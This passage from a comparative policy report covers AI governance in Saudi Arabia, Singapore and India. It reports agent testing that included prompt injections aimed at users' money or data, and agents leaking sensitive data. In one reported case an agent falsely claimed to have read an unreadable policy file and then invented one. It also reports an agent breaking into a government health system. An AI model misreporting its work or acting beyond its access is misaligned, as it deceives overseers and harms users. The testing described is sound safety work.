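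The draft hub law would not make AI safer, because it only decides whose law covers the data. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* confirms that the draft does not regulate AI systems or models. It would not require anyone to test a model, report an accident or limit what a model can do. The draft could also weaken later rules. If an American company ran a frontier model in a hub under American law, the Responsible AI Policy might not apply, and the United States has no comprehensive AI law to replace it. CMS lists the draft as not enacted, and the 2025 consultation is its latest known step.

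### What SDAIA gains from doing both jobs

The best evidence on whether SDAIA can both promote AI and enforce rules comes from the Personal Data Protection Law, which Saudi Arabia issued in 2021, amended in 2023 and made fully enforceable on 14 September 2024. Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*, based on a state news agency text, reported that SDAIA's committees issued 48 decisions confirming violations in 2025. Enforcement of the UAE's data law, also from 2021, was still uncertain in June 2026. Pritchett and colleagues would probably not call the Saudi committees an empty copy of a regulator.

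SDAIA's other work plausibly helped it as a regulator. Its staff run large databases, so they know how leaks happen and what reasonable security costs. A separate regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. SDAIA is also fast, sometimes uncomfortably so. A company has five days to answer an accusation, and its representative must upload proof of authority before seeing the claim, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026).

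The decisions reveal little about AI, though. They concerned unlawful collection or disclosure of personal data, weak security and marketing messages sent without consent. Alsubaie's *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement* describes such marketing as widespread in retail, telecoms and finance. A later batch, reported by the newspaper Okaz, also covered failures to report leaks within 72 hours and to appoint a data protection officer. Neither announcement mentioned an AI system, named an offender or gave the size of a fine, so outsiders can't tell whether SDAIA has ever punished a state-owned company or mostly fines small firms for spam.

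### What the arrangement costs

The law gives the committees less protection than Clyde & Co suggests by calling them independent, though their members do serve fixed terms. Under Article 36, in the English text from the Ministry of Investment (MISA, 2025), SDAIA's president forms each committee and sets its rules of work and its members' pay. The president, or a delegate, must also approve its decisions. Alghamdi, the president, also promotes AI for the Kingdom. In September 2026 he warned about handing important decisions to AI without adequate controls, but added that the aim was not to slow innovation, Al Eqtisadiah reported.

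In 2021, SDAIA was due to supervise the personal data protection law for two years, after which supervision could move to the National Data Management Office, according to *Saudi Arabia issues personal data protection law* (Al-Bosaily, Ooijevaar and Wilkinson, 2021). The move would have changed little because that office belongs to SDAIA, which still supervises the law.

In June 2026 SDAIA issued a Data Monetization Policy, which lets public bodies earn money from products based on government data. The policy bans the sale of raw data, and the data-protection law takes precedence over it. Still, SDAIA now both protects people's records and has a programme that is more successful when officials find more uses for them.

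The fines in Article 36 apply only to private individuals and legal entities. The English translation has "special" capacity, apparently a mistranslation of the Arabic for "private". The maximum fine is 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), or double for a repeat offence. Under Article 39, a public body that breaks the law disciplines its own employees.

Suppose HUMAIN's chatbot leaked a million private conversations. HUMAIN is a commercial company, so the fines probably apply to it, though no published decision has tested this. It would report the leak to SDAIA, whose president would have to approve any penalty against a company that the crown prince chairs. HUMAIN could appeal a fine to a court within 60 days, but if the committee dropped the case, users could not appeal under Article 36, which is open only to those a decision went against. Users could still sue for compensation, but each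 would have to sue individually and prove both the violation and their own losses.

A leak from SDAIA's own systems would be harder still to pursue. SDAIA would be responsible for reporting the leak, receiving the report and investigating it. It could discipline its staff but not fine itself. A resident whose records were leaked could ask a court for damages, the only remedy in the law that doesn't depend on SDAIA.

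## Singapore: voluntary frameworks backed by testing tools

Singapore's government has published guidance on AI since 2018, and no law requires companies to follow it. The government has put most of its effort into software that companies can use to test their own systems and a public institute that works on better tests. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said Singapore would build safeguards while adopting AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026).

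Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where passengers trust planes because hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations apply to each flight. She expects AI to need something similar "in time to come". The comparison is a little awkward for her government, whose AI frameworks are voluntary, unlike aviation rules.

### From principles to software

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the digital industry, has led most of this work. Its privacy arm published the first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The framework's most practical idea was that a company should decide how closely people supervise a system by estimating how likely a wrong decision is and how much harm it would do. A shop can let software recommend products by itself because a bad recommendation does little harm, but a hospital should let software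 only suggest a diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor.

IMDA then tried to make such principles testable. In 2022 it piloted AI Verify, which its *About Trust Technologies* calls a testing framework and toolkit, and in 2023 it released the code for anyone to use. The software runs technical tests on a model, such as checking whether a credit-scoring system makes more mistakes about women than men. A company using it also answers questions about its procedures and supplies supporting documents. The company then gets a report it can show to customers, but the report isn't a certificate because there is no pass mark.

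AI Verify suited models that sort or predict, but not chatbots. In 2024 IMDA published a framework for generative AI, covering areas such as incident reporting, independent testing and the labelling of AI-made content. It also released Moonshot, a tool for testing language models. A later starter kit helps companies test a whole application. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's own instructions and documents, and can fail in ways the model alone would not. In April 2026 IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a trade agency, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, AsiaOne reported.

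### The framework for AI agents

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Teo launched a framework for organisations that build or buy AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by Teo's ministry, lists four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and giving users the knowledge to act responsibly.

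Suppose an online furniture shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent will read a customer's message, look up the order, check the refund policy and send the money.

**Bounding the risks.** The shop first decides whether an agent should handle refunds, then limits what the agent can do. The agent can look up only the order in question and refund only the card that paid for it. It can't change a customer's bank details. The shop caps each refund at S$200 and the daily total at S$5,000, so a fraudster who finds a trick that works every time can take at most S$5,000 before somebody checks the accounts the next morning.

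**Human accountability.** The shop names an employee who answers for the agent and sets checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. A S$900 refund for a sofa would go to that employee, with the order, the customer's photographs and the agent's reasons attached. Teo's ministry is firmest about this part. In May MDDI (2026) told Parliament that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. But people tend to over-trust a system that has often been right, which is known as automation bias. After 500 sensible proposals, the employee may approve the next one without opening the photographs. The shop could check for this by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals each week.

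**Technical controls.** Before launch, the shop tests the agent on invented requests. Some tests should be difficult, such as an email with a prompt injection that tells the agent to send the money elsewhere, or a refund policy file that won't open, in which case the agent should stop and ask. The agent can connect only to services on an approved list. At launch, the shop gives the agent perhaps 5% of requests, logs every action, and pauses the agent if refunds suddenly jump. According to *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, the framework includes both gradual rollout and continuous monitoring.

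**User responsibility.** The shop tells customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, which of their data it can see, and what they must check themselves. It also trains the staff who work with the agent.

IMDA lets the shop set its own refund limits and decide how many tests to run. A careful owner would start with low limits and raise them as the agent proved reliable, but an owner could also cap refunds at S$10,000, run only ten tests, and still claim to follow the framework.

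IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, after only four months. The new version has more than ten case studies of real deployments, and advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026). MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies sent feedback, and that the companies in the case studies include PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google. The companies that supplied the examples also sell AI products or advice, so the cases are more likely to show what worked than what went wrong.

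### The Singapore AI Safety Institute

In May 2024 IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as Singapore's AI safety institute. The centre does the technical work, while IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments. The best public guide to its size is a S$50 million grant (roughly US$39 million) that began in October 2022. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says the grant funds the whole centre, which also works on technology for sharing data safely, so AI testing gets only part of it.

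The institute has no legal power to demand a model from its developer, delay a release or punish anyone. Its published joint tests cover both closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The institute can therefore learn a good deal with roughly the same access as a paying customer. To test models before release, as Britain's institute sometimes does, it would need developers to grant access voluntarily.

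It has specialised in problems that larger institutes tend to neglect, such as how models behave in languages other than English. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that nine members of an international network of safety institutes ran on two models acting as agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 158 tasks in English and eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a prompt injection aimed at the user's money or data. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The test's main purpose was to improve the methods, and Seah and colleagues withheld the models' names.

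### A joint test with Korea

During such joint tests, the institutes noticed that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Singaporean and Korean institutes studied this more closely and published the results in January 2026 in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*.

They wrote 11 scenarios based on ordinary office work. In one, an agent set up accounts and meetings for new employees; in another, it handled refunds; and in a third, it summarised sales from a database full of private details. The agents used simulated copies of real services, such as email, calendars and a code repository. The tests covered a large closed model (A), a large open-weight model (B) and a small open-weight model (C). Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each model, for 660 runs in total.

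For each scenario the researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions. Some covered correctness (whether the agent did the job), and others covered safety, such as requiring that no email contain an API key, a kind of password for software. A fourth model marked the runs, and people checked a tenth of them. The researchers tried to make the data look real because agents in earlier tests had apparently recognised addresses such as bob@example.com as fake and assumed the situation was artificial.

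| Model | Institute | Runs fully correct | Runs fully safe | Runs both correct and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (large, closed) | Singapore | 58.7% | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| A | Korea | 33.6% | 34.5% | 8.2% |
| B (large, open) | Singapore | 39.1% | 35.5% | 13.6% |
| B | Korea | 11.5% | 13.5% | 2.9% |
| C (small, open) | Singapore | 8.2% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| C | Korea | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |

The agents sometimes completed tasks correctly but unsafely, even though they were given written guidelines on handling data and explicit instructions to follow them. In Singapore's runs, Model A finished 64 tasks perfectly but broke at least one safety condition in 21 of them, about a third. In Korea's runs, it broke at least one in 28 of the 37 tasks it finished perfectly. A shop that tested its refund agent only by checking that customers got the right amount would miss most of these failures.

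In one failure especially relevant to the refund example, an agent tried to read a company's data-sharing policy and got an error. It reported that it had read the file, then made up a policy and followed it.

The scores are less reliable than they look in the table. Human reviewers disagreed with the marking model on 18% of the safety judgements they checked. The marking model often counted an agent as unsafe for looking at sensitive data even when nothing left the company, so the true safety rates may be somewhat higher. Model C's safety rate, however, may be too high. In Korea, 82% of its safety conditions never came into play because it had already failed earlier steps, such as sending the email in which it could have leaked data.

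The two institutes used the same models and the same basic scenarios, but Model A was fully safe in 57% of runs in Singapore and 35% in Korea. The institutes attribute this gap to differences in the setup and in the software around each model. The gap matters most for policy, because under a law requiring half of all runs to be fully safe, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

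The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best ones would probably score higher. The researchers didn't name them, so companies can't use the results to choose a model, but they can reuse the tasks and testing software, which the Singapore institute published. A more detailed report on 12 tasks followed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* summarises its conclusion that agents can complete a task and still mishandle data.

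### What binds

Singapore has no general AI law, but it passes narrow laws against specific harms. In 2024 Parliament banned realistic fakes of candidates during election periods. The ban covers images, audio and video that AI or other digital tools have generated or altered to show a candidate saying or doing something that never happened. Election officials can order people and platforms to remove this material, and a social media company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million. The Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets the police order platforms to disable content and accounts linked to crimes, including scams that use AI.

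Other laws apply whether or not a company uses AI. In July 2026 MDDI (2026) gave the example of employers, who will have to hire fairly under the forthcoming Workplace Fairness Act even if software screens the applicants. Software that reads X-rays generally must be registered as a medical device before it can be sold. An employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a barbecued-meat chain, exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses by sending emails with an AI-written script, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). The data-protection law requires companies to report a leak of that size whether a person or an AI wrote the script. Like the Emirati law, it excludes government agencies, but a separate act punishes officials who misuse data.

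Finance has the strictest AI-specific rules. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions and every type of AI. Boards must oversee AI risk, and firms must manage it from an AI system's development to its retirement. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them.

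The guidelines apply in stages. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for the duties on oversight and risk management, and October 2028 for those on controls over each system's life cycle. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence and brings no fine by itself. But MAS inspects banks, and its rating of a bank's risk depends partly on how well the bank follows guidelines. Few banks would ignore that, so these guidelines fall between soft law and binding rules.

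MAS's guidance on AI agents is still incomplete. It proposed safeguards in July and will consult firms again in 2027 on what further guidance is needed (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). In November Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, urged banks and wealth managers to limit agents' freedom with clients' money, asking why an agent should get "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*).

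### The National AI Council and the government's own agents

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council in his February 2026 budget speech and chairs it. Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026) lists the four sectors for its "national AI missions": advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and health care. Wong wants agencies to "act in concert" on research, regulation and investment promotion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore to Form National AI Council Chaired by PM Wong* (2026). He also promised to review regulations and create sandboxes. According to *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* (Teo, 2026), companies and others had set up 70 AI "centres of excellence" in Singapore by May. Teo announced a refreshed national AI strategy in the same speech, on the day IMDA updated the agent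 framework.

Promotion and regulation overlap in finance. On 18 November Gan Kim Yong announced three finance missions, on preventing financial crime, lending to small businesses and safe transactions by agents, according to the *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (2026). Gan is deputy prime minister, a trade minister and the chairman of MAS. MAS, which will decide how far banks may trust agents, is therefore also leading a campaign to promote their use. IMDA has a similar double role and also oversees the safety institute.

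Saudi Arabia's SDAIA has the same conflict, and it also runs the government's data systems. In Singapore, a separate agency, GovTech, builds most government software, though it answers to the same ministry as IMDA. Unlike Saudi Arabia, Singapore has elected members of Parliament who question ministers about AI in public, repeatedly and by name.

Singapore's government has been more cautious than the UAE's about using AI agents in its own work. In November 2025 a member of parliament asked how the government would use agents to automate public servants' work, and MDDI (2025) replied that they could improve efficiency. Eleven months later Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, was still describing trials meant to show how to use agents responsibly, according to AsiaOne. IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency are also testing agents in isolated environments with companies such as Google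 (Chee, 2026). Published accounts of this work are general and give no error rates.

### Is voluntary good enough?

The government's main argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what to require. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether Singapore would mandate content filters and watermarks, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing". The Korean test supports this, because a legal pass mark would be arbitrary if two expert institutes can't get similar scores from the same model. Guidance is also easy to change, which fits Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible choices. The EU, by contrast, has already had to postpone its high-risk duties.

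There is also evidence that voluntary guidance in Singapore can become stricter. MAS published principles on fairness and ethics in AI in 2018, worked with banks on how to apply them, and in March 2026 released a toolkit that 24 financial firms and other organisations had helped to write. The October guidelines followed. The ministry described this route in its July reply, saying that sector guidelines may not be "for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback. The route is slow, since ten years will separate the 2018 principles from the last of the new duties, and it worked in a sector where, unlike in furniture retail, the regulator already licenses and inspects every firm.

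The objection that the frameworks are voluntary is therefore strongest outside finance and medicine. The firms that join pilots and write case studies would probably have been careful anyway. Customers can't easily tell which firms test their agents, so a competitor that skips testing saves money and loses little business.

Better uptake figures would help to settle this. Sixty companies commented on the agent framework, and a little over ten supplied examples. In a 2025 pilot, 17 organisations had specialist firms test their AI applications. These figures don't show how many of Singapore's businesses follow the frameworks or whether those that do have fewer accidents, and companies have no duty to report either of these things. A few dozen companies is a small base for claiming that the approach works in a country where most working-age people use generative AI.

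The government has also avoided saying what would lead it to legislate. In May Sylvia Lim, an opposition leader, asked what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and the ministry replied that it would keep monitoring and adjust the framework. In July it said that regulation depends on how people use the technology, the harm it could do, and whether existing measures work. When another member asked in August whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory rules, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer. The position shifted slightly in October, when Teo told Parliament that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. In the latest known step, on 4 November, Senior Minister of State Jasmin Lau described work with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who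 answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

Unsettled test methods are a good reason not to legislate pass marks, but they don't explain why developers have no duty to report accidents. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health system. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later. In October Alex Yam, a member of Parliament, asked whether developers would have to alert Singapore promptly in such a case. Tan Kiat How cited no such duty. He welcomed companies that take responsibility, argued that Singapore couldn't wait for others to report attacks, and said that the government would keep reviewing its reporting rules.

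Teo had told Parliament the day before that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent. This is weak reassurance because Australia could have said the same in July. A reporting duty would not require an agreed test, and it would give the government the evidence about failures it says it is waiting for. Singapore would struggle to enforce this duty against developers abroad, but OpenAI and Google both have offices there, which gives it more leverage than most countries of its size.

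## India: from voluntary guidelines to a planned AI law

Until mid-2026 India's position was close to Singapore's, with voluntary guidance, stricter rules in a few sectors and no general AI law. On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that a general law was not needed at that stage. Less than six months later the minister responsible for AI said that one was needed. The minister then promised a consultation paper by early November 2026, but it had not appeared a month after that deadline.

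### The November 2025 Guidelines

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which both promotes and regulates AI, published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them after the ministry had received more than 2,500 comments on an earlier draft. The committee took its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

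1. Trust is the foundation: people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it.
2. People first: humans should keep final control as far as possible.
3. Innovation over restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation beats caution.
4. Fairness and equity: developers should design and test systems so that they don't discriminate.
5. Accountability: responsibility depends on an organisation's role, the risk and the care it took.
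6. Understandable by design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability: systems should detect anomalies, withstand shocks and use resources sparingly.

Most of these could appear in any country's AI principles, but the third favours one side. It applies only "other things being equal", but officials rarely have good evidence about a new AI system, so in practice the principle becomes their default when they are uncertain.

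The committee gave several reasons for not having an AI law. Existing laws already covered many harms. The Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code could deal with deepfakes that impersonate someone, and the 2023 data-protection act could deal with training on personal data without consent. India preferred to have each sector's regulator oversee uses of AI rather than regulate the underlying technology. Voluntary measures could change quickly and would produce evidence for later rules. The committee also wanted wide adoption of AI, and advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary.

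The committee thought a law unnecessary "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks, but listed new laws among its long-term steps. It saw gaps in existing law. India bans prenatal sex tests to prevent sex-selective abortion, and the committee worried that people could use AI models that read radiology images to get around the ban. The committee also found that the Information Technology Act's category of "intermediary", which covers search engines and cyber cafes, fits poorly with a chatbot that writes its own answers.

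The committee proposed two new bodies and a larger role for the existing AI Safety Institute. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser and including regulators such as the Reserve Bank, would coordinate policy, advised by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The safety institute would do research, test systems and draft standards, while sector regulators would keep the power to enforce. The committee also wanted a national database of AI accidents, to which companies could report in confidence and without fear of penalties. This would be weaker than a duty to report, which Singapore also lacks. In its summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's Press Information Bureau conceded that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability".

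### Safeguards built into the system

To address that weakness, the committee preferred what Indian officials call the techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into a system's design. For example, a lorry can be fitted with a limiter that prevents it from exceeding a speed limit of 80 km/h, so that compliance doesn't depend on the driver.

The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser set out the approach in a white paper on 23 January 2026 (IANS, *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*). The approach's legal basis is the Information Technology Act and the data-protection law (Werner 2026, *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design*). The safeguards would cover a system's whole life, including consent-based access to data, audit logs and monitoring of the system in use (Independent Directors Databank 2026).

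One such safeguard is already running. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) is a set of technical standards for sharing data with permission, designed by iSPIRT, a volunteer technology group. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* describes a bank that wants to know whether a financial technology firm's customer already has an account at the bank. The firm could simply send the customer's phone number and tax number, but the bank would then hold personal data about someone who might not be its customer, and would have to manage that person's consent and data under the new law.

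With DEPA the two companies use a "clean room", a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operators can't look into. The data goes in encrypted. A separate service, sealed in the same way, holds the keys and releases them only under rules that outsiders can audit. Even its administrators can't take the keys out. A program in the clean room compares the records and gives the bank the answer without showing it the customer's details, so the bank can't misuse them and no inspector has to visit it to check.

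This protects privacy well, but it doesn't check whether the answer is right. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because Samagra Vedika, a system run by the state of Telangana, confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. She was one of thousands of people whose families the system dropped. A clean room would have kept both men's records private but returned the same false match.

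The committee recognised a similar limit. A version of DEPA for training AI models could make the use of personal data easier to audit, but would do little about a model's effects once developers had trained it, and might lower its performance. Critics have also asked whether individual consent can protect people adequately when their data trains a model. Shekhar, in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*, a reply published by iSPIRT, accepts that the question is important and calls the group's handbook on training a draft for discussion. (Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT, sat on the committee that held up DEPA as an example.)

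The white paper acknowledges weaknesses in the technology. According to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, many techno-legal tools are immature, lack common standards and have no formal legal recognition, and deployment will probably keep outpacing safeguards until the tools work at scale. Much of the law behind them isn't ready either, and the data-protection act won't take full effect until 13 May 2027.

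### The governance group and the safety institute

MeitY created the coordinating body in April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group, which differs from the body the committee had proposed. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, chairs it, and the principal scientific adviser is an ordinary member. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* (2026) lists the chief economic adviser and a representative of the national security secretariat as members, but not the Reserve Bank or any other regulator. The group is supposed to hold firms to account and promote AI in key sectors, so India, like the UAE and Saudi Arabia, has put a body that promotes AI in charge of coordinating the rules. Unlike Saudi Arabia's SDAIA, the group doesn't issue fines, which is left to separate regulators.

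One of its tasks is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on the availability of data and skills, the state of the law, and how well workers could adjust. The criteria don't include how badly a mistake could hurt someone, which was also missing from those that Emirati officials discussed in June. Still, the "defer" category at least gives the government a way to say no to a use for now.

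The expert committee followed on 18 April. According to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), its members come from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, and its role is only advisory.

The AI Safety Institute is older than both. Vaishnaw announced it in January 2025, and IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" arrangement in which universities, research institutes and companies take on projects around a small centre within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. When the upper house debated the institute's role in December 2024, the government called it "a key pillar in advancing AI governance" (Rajya Sabha, 2024), which could describe an adviser or a regulator. The Guidelines later resolved this by leaving enforcement to other bodies.

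The network had 13 projects in July 2026, on problems such as bias, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. Five of them came from a second call for proposals, which drew more than 400 applications, according to Press Information Bureau (2025). The other eight date from the first round in 2024, so the total doesn't seem to have grown between October 2025 and July 2026.

The government has not published the institute's staff numbers or a budget for it separate from the Mission's. There is no public record of the institute testing a frontier model, before or after its release. The joint exercise in which Singapore led the fraud tests covered Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak, and one would expect an Indian institute to do that kind of work. A network of universities can produce good tools for finding bias, but it is poorly suited to testing a new model in the two weeks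 before a company releases it, because that requires a permanent team, an agreement with the developer and someone able to keep secrets.

The institute would most naturally study India's own models, but it has a conflict of interest there because the IndiaAI Mission both houses the institute and funds the models. The mission covers up to a quarter of the computing costs of the first companies it chose, and takes equity in return for 60% of that support. The government is therefore a part-owner of companies whose models its institute might have to criticise.

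### Money, chips and ministries

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore (103.72 billion) rupees, or about $1.1 billion. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government has spent it slowly.

| Financial year | IndiaAI Mission, crore rupees |
|---|---|
| 2024–25, actual | 19 |
| 2025–26, original budget | 2,000 |
| 2025–26, revised estimate | 800 |
| 2026–27, budget | 1,000 |

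If the ministry spends this year's full budget, it will have used about 1,820 crore rupees, or 18% of the total, after three years of a five-year programme.

Computing is the part of the Mission that is furthest along. Private companies supply more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI, and the government subsidises their use by start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The companies must offer them at about 115 rupees an hour, a little over a dollar, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). By late July the government had approved 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 projects, which 38,000 chips running day and night would use up in about ten days. The figure may leave out large blocks reserved for training national models. If it doesn't, it suggests that supply is well ahead of approved use. Vaishnaw's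 October promise to guarantee suppliers' usage for up to five years also suggests this.

In March, 78 of the 190 projects approved under the India AI Mission belonged to government entities, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). Ministries also submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI after the international summit that India hosted in February, but the government hasn't reported how many have become working systems.

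The government has chosen 20 proposals for sovereign models, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket released the first models in February. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that in some cases they beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially for understanding documents in Indian languages. The Takshashila Institution says American and Chinese laboratories still lead in general reasoning.

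In October Vaishnaw said that the government would approve a list of companies and let only those bid for AI projects in national and state departments. In November Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to avoid foreign frontier models. Avoiding them would reduce India's dependence on foreign developers, but it would also mean weaker models in some of the areas where mistakes do the most harm.

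### The rules that already bind

India's best-known binding rules on AI concern synthetic media. MeitY published them on 10 February 2026 as an amendment to rules under the Information Technology Act, and they took effect ten days later. They cover audio, images and video that software has made or altered so that a person or event seems real. They don't cover obvious cartoons or text, such as a fake news article.

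The rules work through "safe harbour", which protects a platform from liability for its users' posts as long as it follows the government's requirements. Under the requirements listed in AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a service that lets people make or share synthetic media must try to block unlawful material and label the rest, with a technical marker that identifies the tool used. A large social media company must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with software, and attach the label before the post appears.

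Someone who uploads a faked video of a bank's chairman announcing that the bank is insolvent may declare that it is fake, in which case the platform labels it. If the uploader lies, the platform has to rely on its detection software. If the software misses the fake and a court or the government orders its removal, the platform has three hours to comply, down from 36. For some sensitive material, including deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent, it has two hours, down from 24.

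Short time limits make sense for this kind of harm, since a bank run can start in an afternoon. But a moderator with two hours and a long queue will tend to remove content without reviewing it carefully, and the platform risks its legal protection only if it removes too little. The rules also fit platforms better than the makers of AI tools. The threat of losing safe harbour has no effect on a company that never had it, and the Ravindran committee doubted that the protection applies to many systems that generate content. When asked in Parliament this summer whether chatbots qualify, the government said it depends on the service.

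Since February 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, has held the stock exchanges, depositories and market intermediaries it regulates responsible for the consequences of any AI output they rely on, whether they built the tool or bought it. SEBI's rule came a year before the labelling rules, although Pattanaik describes those as India's first binding rules specific to AI.

In spring 2026 regulators around the world were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The Reserve Bank responded in early June by giving banks and other financial firms until 30 June to submit an assessment of their exposure to cyberattacks that use frontier AI (Nadkarni 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). Each firm had to compare its defences with the threat, list the gaps and get its board to approve the result.

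In May, India's computer emergency team advised organisations to fix critical flaws within hours, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. A bank that takes a month to patch its servers would therefore have found an obvious gap. Four weeks is long enough to list such gaps but much too short to fix them. The board's approval matters more, since directors who have signed a list of weaknesses can't easily claim later that they didn't know about them.

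The order required Indian banks to defend themselves but put no duty on Anthropic, which shows what a country without a frontier developer can do quickly. On 24 June, the Reserve Bank published draft guidance that would extend its model-risk rules to the AI systems banks use, including those bought from other companies. Together, the two measures resemble Singapore's approach to finance, though Singapore's banks got at least a year to prepare.

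### How the government changed its mind

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | MeitY publishes the Guidelines, which see no need for a separate law "at this stage" |
| 19 December 2025 | The government repeats this to Parliament |
| 11 June 2026 | Vaishnaw tells a news agency that India needs a new law specific to AI |
| 9 July 2026 | S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, announces consultations and the start of drafting |
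| 8 October 2026 | Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper within 30 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Vaishnaw says that the paper will come in the coming weeks |
| 6 December 2026 | The Hindustan Times reports that the paper is delayed |

Krishnan, who had signed a foreword to the Guidelines, said in July that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (quoted in Pattanaik). Nadkarni (2026), in a later *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, points out that the planned law's form, scope and relation to existing statutes were all still undecided.

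Vaishnaw's explanation in June was that the world of AI is very different from the one in which Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. This was equally true the previous November, so it can't explain the timing. In October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, and EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he didn't say what had prompted the change.

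The sequence of events suggests that concern about AI and cyberattacks led the government to plan a law. The computer emergency team warned about frontier AI and cyberattacks in April. SEBI issued its own warning on 5 May, naming Mythos, and set up a task force. The emergency team published longer advice on 25 May, and the Reserve Bank issued its order in early June. Vaishnaw spoke days later. The Ravindran committee had tied its view to the current assessment of risks, which had plainly changed within the government by then. No official has confirmed this inference, but it fits the events better than the age of the 2000 Act does.

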